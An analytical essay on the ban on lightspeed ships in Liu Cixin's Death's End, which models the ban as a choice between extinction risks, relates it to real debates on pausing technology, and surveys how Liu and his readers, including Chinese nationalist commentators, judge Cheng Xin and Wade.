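# The lightspeed-ship ban in Liu Cixin's Death's End as a dilemma of technological restraint

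## What happens in the novel

*Death's End* (2010; English translation by Ken Liu, 2016) is the last novel in the Chinese writer Liu Cixin's science fiction trilogy *Remembrance of Earth's Past*, which begins with *The Three-Body Problem*. In the novel, humanity outlaws all work on lightspeed ships, in part because they leave trails in space that could draw an attack from another civilization. Some sixty years later, the engineer Cheng Xin shuts down an illegal attempt to build them. When the attack comes, only a lightspeed ship can outrun it, and almost everyone in the Solar System dies. Building the ships and doing without them both carried a risk of extinction, and the people choosing could not tell which risk was larger. Proposals to prohibit or pause real technologies, advanced AI above all, raise the same kind of question about which risk is larger.

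### The dark forest

Zhang (2024), in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, quotes the two axioms of the trilogy's universe: survival is the primary need of every civilization, and civilizations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays constant. The axioms alone don't make strangers enemies, so Luo Ji, the sociologist who works out the theory, adds what he calls the chain of suspicion. Civilization A cannot tell whether civilization B means well, whether B believes that A means well, what B thinks A believes about B, and so on without end. Two human states could at least judge each other's strength. Across interstellar distances and times, the gap in strength between two civilizations is likely to be huge and impossible to predict, so a harmless neighbor may be deadly by the time anybody checks. The safe policy is to hide and to destroy whoever becomes visible.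 Luo Ji compares each civilization to an armed hunter in a dark forest, and an attack based on this reasoning is called a dark forest strike.

Luo Ji tests the idea by broadcasting the position of a distant star, which some unknown party then destroys. He then threatens to broadcast the location of Trisolaris, a far more advanced civilization in a neighboring star system that has sent a fleet to conquer Earth. Because the two systems are so close, the broadcast would expose Earth as well. The threat of mutual destruction keeps the peace for about sixty years. Then Cheng Xin, whom the public prefers, replaces him as the person who would have to send the signal. Trisolaris expects her not to send it and attacks at the moment of the handover, and she does not send the signal.

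The crews of two distant starships, Gravity and Blue Space, send the broadcast instead. Fandom's *Timeline*, a fan-compiled chronology, puts the destruction of Trisolaris three years and ten months later. The weapon is a photoid, a small projectile that hits one of the system's three suns at close to the speed of light. The Trisolaran fleets have already given up on settling Earth, since others may soon destroy it. According to SuperSummary's *Death's End*, a study guide, scientists work out that the photoid came from a nearby ship, not another star system. A strike on the Sun could therefore come at any time, with little warning.

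### Three plans for survival

Before it leaves, Trisolaris helps humanity twice, once unintentionally. Sophon, the robot that represents Trisolaris on Earth, explains over tea that dark forest strikes are casual and take few resources, and that Trisolaris drew one so quickly because it looked dangerous. Luo Ji infers that a civilization might protect itself by looking harmless. According to Moegirlpedia, a Chinese fan encyclopedia, his questions get Sophon to reveal that there is a way for a civilization to announce that it is harmless.

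Yun Tianming, a former classmate of Cheng Xin, gives humanity help that the Trisolarans did not intend. Centuries earlier, when he was dying of cancer, an intelligence agency launched his brain toward the Trisolaran fleet, hoping to plant a spy, and the Trisolarans grew him a new body. They let him talk to Cheng Xin under surveillance, but will blow up her ship if he gives anything away. He tells her three fairy tales. A committee on Earth decodes two of the hints in them, one about a drive that reaches lightspeed and one about lowering the speed of light. It never works out a third hint, which involves a court painter who kills people by painting them into pictures.

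Governments end up with three plans. Under the Bunker Project, people would move into huge space cities behind Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune, and the planets would shield them when a photoid blew up the Sun. The survivors could then live off what was left of the solar system. In principle this would save everybody, but only from the kind of strike people have already seen.

The second plan, the black domain, would reduce the speed of light throughout the Solar System to below the speed needed to escape the Sun's gravity. Nothing inside could ever leave, so nobody outside would have a reason to attack. The change in lightspeed would also destroy any photoid that crossed the boundary. But humanity would permanently cap its own technology and shut itself off from the universe.

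Lightspeed ships, the third plan, would let some people leave before a strike but protect no one who stayed behind. This violated the trilogy's strongest taboo. Ever since the first news of the Trisolaran fleet, people had treated Escapism, the attempt by a few to flee while the rest must stay, as a crime. Earlier escapes also weakened the case for the ships. Warships that fled an earlier battle had attacked each other for supplies, and Zhang quotes one of their commanders, on trial back on Earth, saying that humans lost in space need "only five minutes to reach totalitarianism".

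### The trails and the law

The drive in Yun Tianming's tales is curvature propulsion. Space is curved, and if a ship could "iron flat the space behind it" (the novel, as quoted by SuperSummary), the more strongly curved space in front would pull it forward. Cheng Xin and her friend AA, an astronomer who runs Cheng Xin's company, get the idea from a paper boat with a piece of soap in its stern. The soap lowers the surface tension behind the boat, and the stronger tension in front pulls it forward.

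In year 8 of the Broadcast Era, the novel's name for the decades after the broadcast, the warning system reports an incoming strike. Crowds rush to the spaceports, where some ships take off early and burn bystanders to death. The report is false, but everyone has seen who owns a ship and who does not, and opposition to lightspeed research hardens.

The alarm began two days earlier, when the two-man crew of an observation post noticed something like a soap bubble in the direction of Trisolaris, and then a larger one at the exact spot where a Trisolaran fleet had gone to lightspeed. These were trails, lasting marks that a curvature drive leaves and that are visible from far away. The Trisolarans had apparently known the danger, since the fleet moved well away from home before it accelerated. Trails near their own star had revealed to any observer that an advanced civilization lived there. A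 ship leaving the Sun by the same means would make humanity look just as dangerous.

According to Moegirlpedia, an international law then completely banned researching or manufacturing lightspeed ships, making even theoretical work toward a drive a crime.

Accounts of the novel disagree about why lightspeed ships were banned. Zhang cites fear that the super-rich would abuse the technology and worry about what space does to people. Some retellings mention only the taboo on Escapism. SuperSummary and Moegirlpedia, which follow the book's events most closely, both link the law to the discovery of the trails. The order of events partly supports them, since governments had kept lightspeed ships on the official list of plans despite more than two centuries of hatred of Escapism. The effect of the anger over the false alarm is harder to isolate, because it arose at almost the same time as the news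 about the trails. Fandom is probably about right to call the ships an "already unpopular idea" when the ban came. The risk of exposure turned opposition into law. Hardly anyone defended the ships because people resented those who could afford to flee, and this resentment probably also explains why the law covered research, which leaves no trail in space.

### The bargain with Wade

The ban came before Wade revealed his program, and everyone who took part in the project after the ban knew that it was a crime. Retellings often confuse this order. Zhang, for example, mentions the ban earlier but then writes that the United Nations decided Wade's program was illegal after he had revealed it, which can suggest that the ban was a response to him.

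Thomas Wade, a ruthless and consistent man, had been Cheng Xin's superior at the intelligence agency that launched Yun Tianming's brain. He once tried to kill her to keep her from taking over Luo Ji's post, and went to prison for it. They meet again later in year 8 as volunteers in a test of the Bunker Project, which uses a bomb to represent the exploding Sun and meteoroids to represent the planets. Wade has seen that she still wants lightspeed ships. He tells her that she lacks the strength of will to build them and asks her to give him her company, the Halo Group, so that he can.

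Cheng Xin agrees on the condition that Wade wake her from hibernation and let her make the final decision if the project ever has "the potential to harm the human race", in the English wording quoted by SuperSummary. Moegirlpedia gives the condition as danger to human lives, which is a lower threshold because a project could kill many people without threatening the species, or kill some while improving everyone else's chances. Wade reluctantly accepts. Ten days later he is running the company, and Cheng Xin and AA enter hibernation.

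### The standoff at Halo City

Wade's people wake Cheng Xin in year 11 of the Bunker Era, a little over sixty years later. By then humanity lives in sixty-four large space cities and about a hundred smaller ones behind the giant planets. The black domain project has stalled because nobody has found out how to slow light across a whole planetary system. Researchers made a microscopic black hole and placed it inside Leda, a moon of Jupiter, but the lead scientist became obsessed with it and fell in.

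Wade's company took on large contracts for the Bunker Project and put much of the profit into lightspeed research. Six years before Cheng Xin wakes, he announced the program publicly because the basic theory was finished and the next stage required practical trials. When the Federation that governs the cities moved to stop him, he declared his research center, Halo City, independent. A Federation fleet now surrounds it. The Federation lets Cheng Xin through the blockade, hoping she can persuade him to back down.

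Inside, Wade cuts off a little of Cheng Xin's hair and moves it across a platform by curvature propulsion. He then shows her his guards, whose rifles are loaded with antimatter bullets that can destroy entire space cities. According to SuperSummary, some of these soldiers are already inside other cities. Wade plans to threaten war and is counting on the Federation to back down. He sees the Solar System as a prison and his cause as a fight for freedom. When Cheng Xin refuses to go along, he tells her that to lose our human nature is to lose much, but "if we lose our bestial nature, we lose everything", a line that Chinese readers still quote. She answers that she chooses human nature and orders him to surrender.

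Cheng Xin does not expect Wade to obey, but he does, because he gave his word. The public at first favors leniency, but the mood turns a week later, when the Federation displays the captured bullets. The authorities dissolve the Halo Group, seize its assets and arrest more than 300 people. A court sentences Wade to death. Cheng Xin visits him once, bringing three cigars, before the state executes him with a laser.

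Cheng Xin makes this decision to prevent a war among fragile cities, each of which a few bullets could wipe out. She is not judging the trails or the ban, a law she has given away a fortune to break and has never said she thinks is right. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Dark Forest and Its Discontents* also attributes her decision to a compassion that will not let her risk civil war between factions with rival visions of technology. After she stops the war, she and AA visit Earth and go back into hibernation, with instructions to wake them if a strike arrives.

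### The strike

Lightspeed research continued after Wade's surrender. According to Fandom, former members of the Halo Group had completed a hidden base on Mercury and resumed the work by year 46. The research was still illegal, but the government tolerated it as long as it stayed secret. Sometime after year 46, the researchers discovered that light travels more slowly inside the trail left by a lightspeed ship. If enough ships left the Solar System at lightspeed, their trails could turn it into a black domain. The banned drive was therefore a way to carry out one of the two plans the law still allowed. The discovery came roughly a century after the ban and at least thirty-five years after Wade surrendered. It persuaded the government to support the work fully, though still in secret. By year 65 the base had three prototype engines, one of them installed in Cheng Xin's own ship, Halo.

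The attack begins in year 66, when observers see an alien ship about a light-year from the Sun launch a small object. The attacker, called Singer, has traced old messages between Trisolaris and Earth and noticed that Earth makes no effort to hide. Singer decides against a photoid because it would leave parts of the system intact, which is where the bunker cities are. He instead uses a dual-vector foil, which looks like a slip of paper and collapses three-dimensional space into two dimensions. The painter in the fairy tale was a warning about this weapon. The crew sent to study the foil fall into the growing plane, and in their last message they report that escaping it requires traveling at the speed of light. Ships that could reach lightspeed would therefore have been enough to save people, though the Los Angeles Review of Books describes them as faster than light.

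Moegirlpedia dates the collapse to year 67, while SuperSummary's chapter headings extend it into year 68. Governments repeal the laws against Escapism, and people flee past Pluto in crowded ships that are far too slow to escape. Cheng Xin and AA, who have just woken, go to Pluto to help the aged Luo Ji rescue works of art from a museum. He waits until they are back aboard Halo to tell them what kind of engine it has and what the trails could have done. He stays on Pluto. The planets, the cities and the Sun flatten within days, and only the two women escape the Solar System.

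Those aboard Halo head for a distant star and learn there that they are not the last humans. The crews of Gravity and Blue Space kept going after they sent the broadcast. By the time Halo arrives, 286 years after the collapse, their descendants have found four worlds to live on. Both ships had left home long before the ban. Blue Space's crew were fugitives from Earth's justice, and Gravity's crew had gone out to arrest them.

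## When the ban would be right, and why it could not be undone in time

The people who passed the ban knew that someone had destroyed Trisolaris, that the same broadcast had exposed the Sun, and that curvature drives leave trails. They did not know what weapon would come or what else a trail could do. Given what they knew, they were choosing between two risks of the same disaster.

Let p0 be the chance that a fatal strike hits the Solar System under the ban, over some fixed period such as the next sixty years. Let p1 be the chance over the same period if people build and fly lightspeed ships, and let e be the share of what matters that gets away on them. Under the ban the expected loss is p0, because a strike takes everything. With the ships it is p1 × (1 − e), because a strike takes only what stayed behind. The ban is the better choice when

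p0 < p1 × (1 − e).

This condition is equivalent to e < 1 − p0/p1, so whether the ban is right depends on e and the ratio of the two risks.

The lawmakers had one piece of evidence that p1 was higher than p0. Trisolaris, whose trails marked it as advanced, lasted less than four years after the broadcast, while Earth was still intact in year 8. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, gives a reason from outside fiction to expect a difference, which is that any craft able to cross between stars in a reasonable time is also a weapon. A thousand kilograms moving at 99 percent of the speed of light carries the energy of about 131 gigatons of TNT, about twenty times the world's nuclear stockpile. Starfaring could therefore look threatening even if nobody aboard means harm.

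Korhonen still thinks unprovoked preventive attacks are unlikely, because an attacker could rarely be sure of escaping retaliation. In 1954 an American military study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before its thermonuclear arsenal grew. No state has ever acted on such a plan, in large part because of fear of retaliation. In the novel the attackers stay hidden, which removes most of that fear. If Korhonen is right about the real universe, p0 and p1 are both small, but the test for the ban changes only if their ratio changes.

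### What counts as getting away

The figures used here, p0 = 0.3 and p1 = 0.6, are illustrative, since nobody in the novel could have measured them. If what matters is how many people live, and 1,000 out of a billion escape, then e is one in a million. The expected loss from building is then about 0.6, or 600 million deaths, against 300 million under the ban, so the ban is better. If what matters is whether humanity continues, and a thousand founders would preserve nine tenths of that value, then e = 0.9. The expected loss from building falls to 0.06, and the loss under the ban is five times as large. With these figures, the ban is better when e is below 0.5, and building is better when e is above it.

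Two people could therefore agree on everything about strikes and trails and still disagree about the law. The dispute over Escapism is mostly about e. Those who called flight a crime were thinking of individual people, nearly all of whom would be left behind, while Wade was thinking of the future of the species. Some opponents would have objected to the ships even if they put nobody else at risk. That amounts to setting e at zero or below, treating the survival of a privileged few as worthless or as an insult to everyone else.

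People who cared about survival could also doubt that the travelers would preserve much of it. *Liu's "Death's End" (2010)* (2021), a detailed synopsis on a personal blog, adds that the crew of Bronze Age, one of the escaped warships, had eaten the dead of another ship. Anyone who took this as typical of life in deep space had reason to set e low.

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) examines a real choice that raises much the same problem. It weighs the health and income that faster science brings against the chance that it helps someone engineer a deadly virus. If civilization is certain to survive, the benefits outweigh the risks as long as the new dangers add less than roughly 0.15 percent to annual mortality. Once extinction is possible, the answer depends on what the long-run future is worth. In one version of the model, which uses subject experts'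 forecasts, faster science is a bad bet if the future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. Placing a high value on the distant future counts in favor of the technology in Liu's novel but against it here, so caring about the long run does not by itself favor restraint.

The broadcast had also removed much of the ban's potential benefit. Since p1 cannot exceed 1, the ships can add little risk when p0 is high. If p0 were 0.9, the ban could reduce the expected loss by at most 0.1, and it could be the better choice only if less than a tenth of what mattered escaped. A ban on trails would have made far more sense before the broadcast, when third parties had less reason to look at the Sun. Someone who thought a strike was inevitable could still support the ban to delay the strike, since a few extra decades for a billion people is a great deal.

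By the blog's account, a couple of hundred people from the crews of Gravity and Blue Space turned back toward Earth after the broadcast, while the rest went on into deep space. Those who went on are too few to matter much in a count of lives, but they could keep humanity going if everyone at home died. Suppose they had already secured a share f of what matters, and new ships would still bring the total to 0.9. The loss from the ban is then 0.3 × (1 − f), which is smaller than the 0.06 loss from building when f is above 0.8. The crews later founded lasting settlements, but in year 8 nobody on Earth could have counted on that.

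### The trail as a shield

Nobody in year 8 knew that the trails of enough departing ships could form a black domain. Suppose a black domain would prevent the strike with probability 0.8, and that the danger would stay at 0.6 if it failed. The expected loss from building the ships is then 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, even if only lives count and hardly anyone escapes, compared with 0.3 under the ban. With these figures, building is better if the shield has a more than even chance of working.

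The mark that made the ships dangerous could also have protected the people who stayed behind, but discovering this required research on the drive. By forbidding that research, the lawmakers kept themselves from learning something that would have led them to repeal the ban.

A black domain permanently isolates the people inside it and caps their technology. Let c be the share of what matters that people lose by living this way. The loss from building is then 0.12 + 0.8c, which is below the ban's 0.3 as long as c is under about 0.22. Someone who cares about people now alive might put c near zero, while someone who wants humanity to spread among the stars might put it above 0.5 and would then prefer even the ban to a black domain with nobody living outside it.

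Public opinion in the novel split roughly along this line. SuperSummary describes two factions after the ban. One saw safety in expansion and new worlds, supported the bunkers, and feared that the black domain would be a trap. The other, frightened by what had happened aboard Bronze Age, accepted the domain as the best way to preserve humanity. The trails could have given each side much of what it wanted. Ships have to leave to lay down the shield, so the people who wanted to go could have protected those who wanted to stay.

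### Research without flight

Ships leave trails only when they fly, so the lawmakers could have allowed theoretical work, or even construction, and banned only flight. The most permissive version of such a law would have kept finished ships docked until the warning system reported a strike. A trail does no further harm at that point, because the attack is already on its way. In the model, p1 falls to p0, and the ban is then the worse choice for any e above zero.

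There were good reasons to doubt that such a rule would hold. The false alarm had shown how the owners of ordinary ships behaved in a panic, and a docked lightspeed fleet would have tempted people far more. Engines also need test flights, which would have left trails. Testing far from the Sun might have partly solved this, much as the Trisolaran fleet had moved well away from home before it accelerated, but the lawmakers would have had to trust that no observer would connect a distant trail with the Sun.

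The mathematician John von Neumann thought lines of this kind seldom last. In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, he argued that useful and harmful techniques are too entangled for anyone to sort "the lions from the lambs". He expected any separation of secret from open science to last perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a delay of several years can be worthwhile if a better defense might arrive in that time. The lightspeed drive is an extreme case of von Neumann's point, because the same trail causes the harm and provides the protection.

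Whether research was worth the risk depends on two more guesses: r, the chance that it uncovers the shield, and b, the chance that it ends in an unauthorized flight. Finding the shield lowers the expected loss from 0.3 to 0.12, ignoring the drawbacks of isolation. An unauthorized flight raises it from 0.3 to 0.6. Research is then worth allowing if r is more than about 1.7 times b. Even a 5 percent chance of finding the shield, with no chance of an unauthorized flight, lowers the expected loss by 0.009, or nine million lives out of a billion. This gain is option value, the value of keeping a choice available until more is known, and it exists even if nobody expects the discovery.

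Wade's actions show that b was well above zero. He armed his followers when the ban left them no legal way to continue, so the ban probably also raised the risk of a breakout.

### Precaution in both directions

Supporters of the ban could appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that people need not wait for proof of harm before they act against a grave danger. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The lightspeed ban is close to stronger versions, which forbid a risky activity until its backers show that it is safe.

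The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle gives no guidance when every option carries a grave risk. It rules out the ships, which may draw a strike, but also the ban, which may leave everyone trapped when a strike comes, and the black domain, which nobody can reverse. Sunstein argues that people feel the principle guides them because they attend to the dangers that come easily to mind and overlook the rest. In year 8 astronomers could see the trails and the deaths at the spaceports were recent, while the only hint of the weapon that eventually came was a painter in a fairy tale.

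Sunstein allows that when nobody can estimate the probabilities of catastrophes, it may make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule favors the ships, since the worst outcome with them leaves a thousand more survivors than the worst outcome without them. But it would still favor them if flying made a strike certain, which anyone counting lives would find hard to accept. The lawmakers therefore had to make some guess about p0 and p1.

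### How the ban locked in

Uncertainty supplies one decent argument for the ban. When new information may arrive, it is usually wise to choose the step that can be reversed, and a legislature can repeal a ban but a ship's trail lasts. Repeal, however, only restores permission to design the engines and build the ships. If that work takes twenty years, the repeal has to come at least twenty years before the strike. After that it would be too late, even if every legislator wanted to end the ban.

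The Bunker Project made an early repeal less likely. Moving humanity into the new cities took an enormous share of its labor, and engineers had designed the cities to protect people from an exploding Sun. The people who moved there had good reason to believe in the project, so they had little reason to fund a rival plan. They felt prepared, a mood SuperSummary calls complacency, even though they had stopped official work on lightspeed ships and could not make a black domain.

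Under the ban, only people willing to break the law worked on the drive. Even with a rich company behind them, Wade's researchers had used it to move only a few hairs by the time Cheng Xin woke. The legal black domain project concentrated on a microscopic black hole, while the way to slow light lay in research that its scientists were barred from doing. The arrests after Wade's surrender then broke up the only experienced team.

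The government had no obligation to review the law. The retellings mention no expiry date or condition for a review, although an obvious occasion for one arose when the black domain project stalled and left only one of the three plans working. The only provision for review in the story is Cheng Xin's private bargain with Wade, which let her do nothing except stop the work.

A risk of 0.3 over sixty years is about 0.6 percent a year, so each decade of delay in building a shield carried nearly a 6 percent chance of a strike. Clancy describes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner with a similar logic, in which faster growth can make each year more dangerous but still lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous period. In the novel, officials fully backed the work only after the discovery about the trails. Because they backed it in secret, the base on Mercury could not recruit or build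 on the scale of a public program.

The base had needed about twenty years or more to build its three prototype engines. At that pace, a repeal would have had to come by about year 46 at the latest, twenty years before anyone saw the attacker, and earlier still to allow time to build a fleet. An uninterrupted program after year 11 might have produced engines around year 30, leaving more than three decades to build ships. These are rough guesses, but the actual warning gave people only a year or two, so repealing the laws against Escapism at that point could save no one.

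The lawmakers could have foreseen that any plan to lift the ban when danger appeared relied on a warning that might never come. According to SuperSummary, the thirty-five observation units could give warning of a photoid only if it came from far away, and the one that destroyed Trisolaris did not.

### Cheng Xin's own choice

Cheng Xin faced a different decision at Halo City. The lawmakers compared two chances of the same future strike, and they had the power to write exceptions and review dates. She had to respond to an armed standoff, with some of Wade's soldiers already inside other cities. If a billion people were divided equally among the sixty-four large cities, losing one city would kill more than fifteen million. She had to weigh that risk against the value of a drive that had so far moved only a single strand of hair.

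Nobody yet knew that trails could protect those who stayed, so Wade's success could be expected to save very few people and make a strike likelier for the rest. If the aim was to save the most lives, Cheng Xin was right to refuse, even if she thought war improbable. Her refusal is harder to defend if the aim was to keep humanity from extinction. With the earlier figures, the ships cut the expected loss from 0.3 to 0.06, a gain of 0.24, or 0.12 if the drive had only a 50% chance of ever carrying people. On that basis, she should have let Wade make his threat unless the chance of a war that killed everybody was above roughly one in eight. Many people would refuse anyway, because the calculation ignores any objection to threatening mass murder.

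Liu's *Death's End* (2010) attributes the late discovery of the shield to Cheng Xin's decision to stop Wade, but the dates only partly support this. Her order interrupted the work for at most thirty-five years, and by then the ban had already held back the whole field for more than sixty. She also could not legalize the research. Only the Federation could have offered to let Wade run his trials legally if he gave up his weapons.

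## How Liu and his readers judge the decision

### The case against the ban

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, blames the law itself. In The Roots of Progress' *The theme of the Three-Body Problem trilogy*, he finds only two "unforced errors" in the whole story. People chose Cheng Xin over Wade to hold the threat against Trisolaris, and they prohibited research into lightspeed travel. With the technology in hand, those who wanted safety could have sealed themselves in while the others left. Crawford concludes that people should have let Wade have his way, though he is plainly uncomfortable with a story that vindicates so ruthless a man. (Wade was not in fact available for the first job. According to Moegirlpedia, he lost his eligibility by trying to kill Cheng Xin, and she ran against six other men.)

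Crawford blames nearly everything else that goes wrong on ignorance that no effort could have overcome. People studied how Trisolaris was destroyed and built the bunkers to withstand the same kind of attack, but then an enemy they had never seen used a different weapon. He thinks the trilogy's message is that humanity is helpless against forces it cannot understand, and he calls that theme "detestable".

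These two judgments are somewhat in tension. If ignorance excuses the bunkers, it should partly excuse the ban too, because nobody in year 8 knew that trails could shield anyone. But the ban, unlike the bunkers, helped keep people ignorant. Crawford's charge is therefore strong against outlawing research but much weaker against outlawing flight alone, which would have left scientists free to find out what a trail does.

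Other readers attack the older rule behind the law, that nobody may escape unless everybody can. Passengers on a sinking ship with too few lifeboats can draw lots or put the children in first. Smashing the boats would make the passengers equal, but only by making some worse off and nobody better off, which philosophers call leveling down. If the rich would have taken all the places on the lightspeed ships, that was a reason to hand out the places fairly rather than ban the ships.

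The best reply to the lifeboat comparison is that a lightspeed ship, unlike a lifeboat, might have put the people left behind in more danger by drawing an attack on them. People could make that argument only after astronomers had seen the trails, and by then Escapism had been hated for more than two centuries. Before that, the most respectable argument for the rule was that owners of escape ships would have less reason to pay for defenses they did not expect to need. That worry was reasonable, but a government could have addressed it by taxing the owners.

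A more general objection is that nobody can predict what research into an unexplored subject will find, so people who avoid it out of fear will also miss things they badly need. The trail's use as a shield is an example. But research can also lead to unforeseen dangers. In the novel, other civilizations' research has turned the laws of physics into weapons such as the foil, and their wars have already destroyed most of the universe's original dimensions.

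So the objection needs some reason to expect that research will help more than it hurts. The novel provides a good one, because the likely attackers were already far ahead of humanity and nothing learned in the Solar System would improve their weapons. The remaining danger was what people might do with the drive themselves. The objection is much weaker when the research itself is the main source of danger.

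### Liu on stopping technology

Liu's own views are close to Crawford's. In *Sci-Fi Phenom Liu Cixin on Fame, Morality and the Future*, Wang describes interpreting for him on a tour of Germany in October 2018. "The greatest danger of science and technology is to stop its development," he told an audience there, adding that Chinese intellectuals do not agree with him. He accepted that technology brings disasters, citing last century's nuclear confrontation, which he thinks almost destroyed humanity. He still wanted development to continue because, he said, everything on Earth ends eventually and only technology can get a species off the planet before then.

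Liu returned to the subject on March 28, 2026, in a panel discussion published as 米, 刘 and colleagues (2026), *现实的引力与想象的边界* ("The Gravity of Reality and the Boundaries of Imagination"). Another panelist asked whether he still believed humanity's future must lie among the stars. Liu said yes, citing H. G. Wells's view that humans will either spread through the universe or die out. He conceded that people do not need interstellar flight in the short term, and he thinks Elon Musk's plan to settle Mars makes no sense. But he said that a future without interstellar flight is bound to be dim, however good it is in other ways.

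Liu was not talking about the lightspeed ban on either occasion, and his argument applies to only part of it. Someone who thinks on the scale of Wells's choice can accept a fifty-year ban, provided that it ends. But Liu's view rules out permanent confinement, so by his standard a black domain is a failure even if it works perfectly. He would presumably have sided with those in the novel who saw the domain as a trap.

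He also seems to care more about whether civilization continues than about who continues it. In an October 2026 interview with the *People's Daily*, 陈 (2026), *《三体》发表20年，人民日报对话刘慈欣*, Liu said that humans evolved to survive in the wild and will never spread through the universe with the abilities they have, but that artificial intelligence might. That future might not belong to humans, he said, but it would still have meaning. Someone who believes this will place a very high value on one small ship getting away, which is nearly enough by itself to decide against the ban.

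None of this means that Liu believes in the dark forest. When German audiences kept asking whether he did, he answered that the trilogy describes one possibility among many, "one of the darkest", and that a responsible writer warns readers of the worst. When a bookseller suggested that the books were a game of the mind and not a worldview, Liu said that "game" was a very accurate word. By 2026 he sounded more worried. He told the *People's Daily* that if he could go back twenty years, he would hesitate to include some of the dark material. He had used it to attract readers, and people now take it for a real law of the universe. He said he felt as if he had lit a fire he could not control.

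These disclaimers apply only to the trilogy's picture of the universe. On the same tour, Liu gave his opinion about halting technology, speaking for himself. He probably does dislike bans of this kind, but the reasons he gives concern the distant future of life on Earth, and a person can assess them without having read the novel.

### The charge against Cheng Xin

Liu has judged Cheng Xin harshly. Zhang quotes a comment of his that appears in the legal scholar Chen Qi's article *The Clash of Civilizations and the Culture Self-Consciousness* (2016). Liu said that Cheng Xin would think herself great and unselfish and her principles universal, but that she cares about the peace of her conscience and not about the consequences of her choices. People with a larger love, he said, would think of humanity as a whole. "Sacrificing one's conscience is much harder than sacrificing one's life." In Germany,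 he made the related argument that morality has to change with its surroundings, or the result is self-destruction.

Many Chinese fans go further. One reading on Moegirlpedia traces the fault to Cheng Xin's adoptive mother, who found her as a baby on a park bench, kept her, and lost the boyfriend she was with that evening as a result. On this reading, since the police could have taken the child, the mother hurt someone close to her in order to enjoy feeling kind, and Cheng Xin later hurt all of humanity for the same reason.

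Some of the hostility rests on a forged letter attributed to Liu. Near the end of the novel, Cheng Xin gives back almost all the matter of a small private universe so that the main universe can collapse and begin again, but she leaves a five-kilogram ecosphere behind. In the letter, which circulated among fans, those five kilograms ruin the renewal. According to Moegirlpedia, Liu has declared the letter a fake.

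His genuine criticism does not fit the standoff at Halo City well. Wade was about to threaten cities with weapons that could destroy them, so Cheng Xin could have weighed the consequences and still refused. Appealing to "humanity as a whole" does not settle what she should have done either, since saving the most lives and saving the species favored different choices. She had also given away her company so that Wade could break the law, which someone mainly concerned with a clean conscience would not do.

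The survivors in the novel judge Cheng Xin less harshly than Liu does. Peter Berard, reviewing the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, calls her decision about the ships her "second great error" and one that many science fiction fans find unforgivable. He describes it as declining to invest in the technology, although she had put her whole company into it. But he also points out that the surviving humans she meets later do not condemn her. They tell her that her decisions were complicated and that nobody could have known the right choice. This is generous, since at least one of them, a scientist from Gravity, was alive only because his ship had kept going.

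She was also carrying out what most people wanted. According to Moegirlpedia, she went back into hibernation afterward because of the public's adoration. It is therefore strange to blame her alone for the outcome, although public support doesn't make her decision correct, since the public in these novels is often disastrously wrong.

### Cheng Xin and Wade in Chinese politics

Readers still treat it that way, and Zhang's study is largely about how they use the idea. She describes Cheng Xin as one of the characters most hated in the trilogy's online communities. Those who hate her most include the "industrial party", a loose group of Chinese techno-nationalists. They see the world as a contest in which advanced countries threaten the survival of backward ones, and they despise anything they consider sentimental. They call Cheng Xin a *shengmu*, or "holy mother", an insult for people who show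 too much compassion, and a *baizuo*, or "white left", an insult for progressive liberals.

Some readers also apply the story to real people and countries. Zhang cites a columnist on the Chinese site Sohu who says Cheng Xin ended civilization "in the name of love and equality" and reads her as a satire on feminists and gay rights activists. Another writer, with about 100,000 followers on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, claims that long peace has feminized Norway. This writer compares Norwegian politicians to Cheng Xin, and compares the far-right mass murderer Anders Behring Breivik to Wade. In a popular Zhihu thread about why people gave Cheng Xin control of the deterrent, the Communist Youth League's official account compared Earth to China and Trisolaris to the United States, in an answer that more than 80,000 users voted for.

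Chen makes a related argument in an academic article. He reads the third novel as the story of "the last man", a term Zhang traces to Francis Fukuyama's worry that peace and prosperity leave people with nothing to strive for. Chen thinks today's elites should reconsider their moral values in case humanity ever faces such a clash.

Zhang expects that much of this would disturb Liu. She says that the trilogy does not endorse totalitarianism, and that a novel can depict a world ruled by force without recommending one. She objects that Liu puts morality, democracy and destruction on one side and reason, autocracy and survival on the other, then creates a permanent threat so that anyone who wants to live has to pick the second. She sees the same habit in a question he asked the historian Jiang Xiaoyuan at a public event in 2007. Liu asked him to imagine that the two of them and the woman chairing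 the event were the last people alive, and that the men could survive only by eating her. Zhang notes that this gave only the men a choice. Jiang said he would not eat her, and Liu called that irresponsible.

The division also runs along gender lines. The men of the novel's peaceful era have become soft and feminine, and Berard thinks the book's basic conflict is between Cheng Xin's compassion, which Liu presents as womanly, and the cold logic of men and the cosmos. Ireland, in *Empathy, War, and Women*, objects to the lesson that femininity is incapable of war. She argues that empathy, understood as skill in modeling what another mind wants, can be a formidable weapon, and that Cheng Xin could have deterred Trisolaris by pretending to be ruthless. This is hard to reconcile with the plot, since the Trisolarans attacked precisely because they thought she was kind. Ireland's idea would have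 worked better at Halo City, where someone who understood what both Wade and the Federation would accept might have negotiated an agreement.

Zhang's complaint about the false choice is persuasive, and the events of the novel support it better than she allows. Wade's antimatter bullets did not help anyone survive. The researchers on Mercury later discovered the shield without threatening anybody. They needed time and an official willing to leave them alone. Wade himself surrendered to keep a promise, which a man who had put morality aside would be unlikely to do. Readers who quote his line about bestial nature as a law of survival have to ignore much of what happens to him.

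### An outcome the author chose

Nearly all the harsh verdicts rely on how the novel ends. China Daily's *Long-term view best option for humanity* says mildly that the characters make choices that are moral in context but look "foolish and shortsighted" from a cosmic distance. But only the reader can judge from that distance. The people who passed the law did not know which weapon would come, and it came because Liu chose to write the story that way.

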